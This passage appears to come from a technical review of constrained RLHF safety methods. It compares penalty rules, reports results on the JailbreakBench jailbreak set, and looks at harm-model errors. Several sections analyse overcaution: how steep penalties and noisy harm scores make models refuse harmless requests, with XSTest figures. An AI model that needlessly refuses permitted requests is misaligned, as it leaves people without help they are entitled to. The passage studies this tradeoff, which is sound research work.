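|---|---|---|
| Average (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – |
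| All ranks equally | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| One rank only | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| Worst ranks only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| All ranks, with exponentially more weight on the worst | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% |

Weighting all ranks equally did no better than limiting the average, because the formula counts ranks that improved and ignores ranks that got worse. Large improvements among harmless answers can therefore make up for severely harmful ones. Putting more weight on the worst ranks raised the share of safe answers by 3 or 4 percentage points. CVaR weights made the model somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF did, while exponential weights left it about as helpful.

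These gains are much smaller than those Peng and colleagues report, partly because the baseline was already 93% safe. Chittepu and colleagues had given it a limit of −10, which is stricter than a limit of 0.

### A fixed penalty on the excess

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a hinge penalty of fixed slope, arguing that an adjustable multiplier makes training unstable and needs constant tuning. It also objects that methods with adjustable multipliers guarantee compliance only on average over training steps, though this objection may be too broad. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two multiplier methods converge to a global solution when a user and a model interact over an open-ended sequence of turns.

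The fixed hinge applies to average harm, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. In each training batch, the algorithm calculates the average harm score. If the average is over the limit, it penalizes each answer's harm with a fixed weight, and otherwise it ignores harm. With a weight of 1, the refusal in the first table scores highest while the penalty is on, and the dangerous answer scores highest while it is off.

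The theorem described earlier limits the best policy's excess harm if the slope is at least the largest possible reward divided by the allowed excess. Its proof also assumes that the best compliant policy has a non-negative average reward, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. This may be false for scores learned from comparisons, because they have no fixed zero. Without the assumption, the same argument requires a slope twice as large.

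The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the trained models meet their limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) similarly criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. In the stricter approach of *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), every version of the model that runs during training has to meet the harm limits, including versions that exist only to collect feedback.

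*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also changes the harm model, so its most useful experiment separates the effects of the two changes. The researchers trained a language model for each combination of harm model and rule, then tested each one on the 200 jailbreaks in JailbreakBench, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. People and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, judged the answers.

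| Harm model | Rule | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adjustable price | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Adjustable price | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Switching from the adjustable penalty to the hinge and replacing the harm model both raised the share of safe answers, and replacing the harm model helped slightly more. The switch to the hinge raised the share by 10.5 percentage points with the old harm model and 20.5 with the new one. Replacing the harm model raised it by 14 points under the adjustable penalty and 24 under the hinge. On the researchers' own prompts, the gains, in the same order, were 6 and 18 points for the hinge and 11 and 23 for the harm model.

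The comparison of rules still confounds the penalty's shape with its strength. The hinge's weight was fixed at 20, whereas Safe RLHF's published runs started with a weight of 0.5 or 1. It is also unclear how often the hinge was inactive. The new harm score runs from 0 to 1, but the paper lists its limits as −0.4 and −0.5. If the limits are really negative, every batch exceeds them, and the hinge becomes a constant penalty with a weight of 20. If the minus sign is just notation and the limit is 0.5, a batch in which four answers out of ten score 0.99 and the rest score 0.05 averages 0.43 and gets no penalty.

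The strength of the penalty matters. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, about half the answers to jailbreaks were still unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, the harm model rated every answer safe, but helpfulness dropped considerably because the penalty suppressed many borderline answers that were safe and useful.

A limit on each answer is easier to apply when choosing among finished answers, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses one at this stage. It generates ten answers to each prompt and picks the one with the highest helpfulness after a hinge penalty on that answer's harm score. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful. With Safe RLHF, the same procedure gave 49 safe answers, of which 44 were also helpful.

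### Correcting faster when the limit is broken

An adjustable price reacts late. It is still low when violations begin, and it stays high for a while after they end, so training can swing between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the adjustable price but adds a second term that responds immediately. The effective price is

λ + α × (excess over the limit) / (steepness)²,

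where steepness is the length of the gradient of the constrained quantity, so it measures how strongly that quantity responds to a change in the model's parameters. The added term is zero whenever the policy complies.

Suppose the excess is 0.2 and α is 0.5. The term adds 0.4 to the penalty weight if the steepness is 0.5, but only 0.025 if it is 2. In both cases, a full correction step would remove about half the excess. Without this scaling, a step large enough for a steepness of 0.5 would overshoot badly at a steepness of 2.

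The extra term comes from a quadratic penalty, which has zero slope at the limit, but the multiplier can supply a slope there. Belouadah and colleagues prove that adding the term does not change the first-order conditions for a solution.

The CSPO experiments covered nine simulated control tasks and no language models. In five tasks, a robot had to move forward without going too fast, and in the other four it had to reach goals while avoiding unsafe areas. On those four, CSPO earned more reward than any other method that stayed within the limit. On one of them, PointGoal, it scored 23.8, compared with 21.8 for an ordinary multiplier method. APPO, an earlier method that adds a quadratic term without adjusting for steepness, scored 23.1, so the quadratic term may account for most of CSPO's gain over the multiplier method.

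CSPO was not always best. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored about 2,008, while a competing method scored 2,871 within the same limit. Belouadah and colleagues warn that the steepness estimate becomes unreliable when violations are rare or the constraint changes abruptly. That could be a problem for language models, which usually receive one harm score at the end of an answer.

### Letting the safety score take over

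Meta used a gate when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. If an answer's safety score fell below a cut-off, that score replaced the helpfulness score, so no amount of helpfulness could compensate for a violation. With a gate, the dangerous answer in the first table gets −6 however helpful it is. With a hinge of 0.5, it would win if its helpfulness rose from 4 to 6.

Replacing the score also preserves the differences between harmful answers, which a plain pass/fail gate would discard.

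The size of the jump at the cut-off depends on how helpful the answer is. The borderline answer loses 2.7 points by exceeding the limit by 0.2, and a more helpful answer would lose more. But a poor answer with a helpfulness score of −1 would gain, because exceeding the limit by 0.2 raises its total to −0.2. The developer therefore has to put the two scores on compatible scales, so that a harmful answer never gains from the switch.

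Peng and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* don't include a gate of this kind in their experiments. Peng and colleagues' own algorithm is the closest. It sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers, then trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones and on a mixture of helpfulness and harm for the unsafe ones.

### Refusing harmless requests or tolerating mild harm

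A sharp limit can make a model refuse harmless requests when the harm score is noisy. Suppose a useful and harmless answer contains words that raise its harm score. The score averages 0, exactly at the limit, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how helpful the answer has to be for its average reward to exceed that of the refusal from the first table.

| Rule | Helpfulness needed |
|---|---|
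| Hinge 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gate | 0.8 |
| Hinge 3 | 1.2 |
| Price 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Price 1 | 4.0 |

The steep hinge favours refusal more than the gate does, so the gate's jump is not the main problem. The two linear penalties favour refusal most, and would do so even without noise, because they reward the refusal for its harm score of −4. Safe RLHF's penalty weight falls again if widespread refusals bring average harm below the limit. But the same weight applies to all prompts, so when dangerous requests raise it, the model also becomes more inclined to refuse harmless ones.

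A gentle hinge has the opposite drawback. At a slope of 0.5, the borderline answer outscores the careful one because it gains 0.5 points in helpfulness and loses only 0.1 to the penalty. The slope has to exceed 2.5 to reverse this. At that slope, the harmless but suspicious answer needs a helpfulness of 1.0 instead of 0.2 to outscore a refusal. A developer who wants fewer mildly harmful answers therefore has to accept more needless refusals, unless the harm model improves.

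The published evidence on refusals is limited. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Human judges found that the model trained with the new harm model and the fixed hinge responded correctly to 225 of the harmless prompts and correctly refused 191 of the harmful ones. The figures for Safe RLHF's model were 221 and 179. At the chosen weight, the stronger penalty evidently didn't cause more needless refusals, perhaps because the better harm model offset its effect.

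### When the harm score is wrong

Every rule depends on the harm score, and errors matter most near the cut-off. Even people often disagree about harm. In Dai and colleagues' data, annotators agreed with one another on safety 66.5% of the time. The harm model Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or unsafe, and correctly identified the more harmful of two answers 70.4% of the time.

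*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports far worse results for this kind of harm model. On 1,000 test answers, Safe RLHF's harm model flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The paper's new harm model, trained on the same data, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones.

The old harm model's poor result is hard to reconcile with other work. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Safe RLHF's harm model passed only 9.4% of 1,000 answers written by the Safe RLHF model. When Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF's harm model to grade answers from a released Safe RLHF model, it passed 90.6%. The prompts were different, but a gap this large suggests that the two teams used different versions of the harm model or read its scores differently. If so, the experiment that tested each harm model with each rule may overstate how much a better harm model helps.

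The paper attributes the old model's errors to its training. In its account, five answers yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero, into the unsafe range, merely because another answer is safer. In its worked example, a safe answer ends up at +0.1. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes the labels of both answers in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With one label term per comparison, the safe answer in that example would end up at −0.45, within the safe range.

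The new harm model learns only from safe and unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues had tried a similar approach, using a safety classifier's output as the harm score. They found that it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The quality and variety of the labels may matter more than whether the model learns from labels or comparisons.

Of 898 answers that the new harm model passed, human experts judged 56 unsafe. A stricter limit would catch some of these 56 but also flag more harmless answers, and changing the penalty's shape would not catch any of them.

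A classifier's score reflects how confident the classifier is that an answer is unsafe, so, like a score learned from comparisons, it doesn't measure severity. A clear but minor insult could score 0.95 while ambiguous instructions for a dangerous procedure score 0.6. A graded penalty would then punish the insult more. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its labels don't capture degrees of harm and suggests severity scales as future work. Until the harm score reflects severity, a graded penalty will be lighter for answers the classifier is unsure about, which are not necessarily the mild ones.
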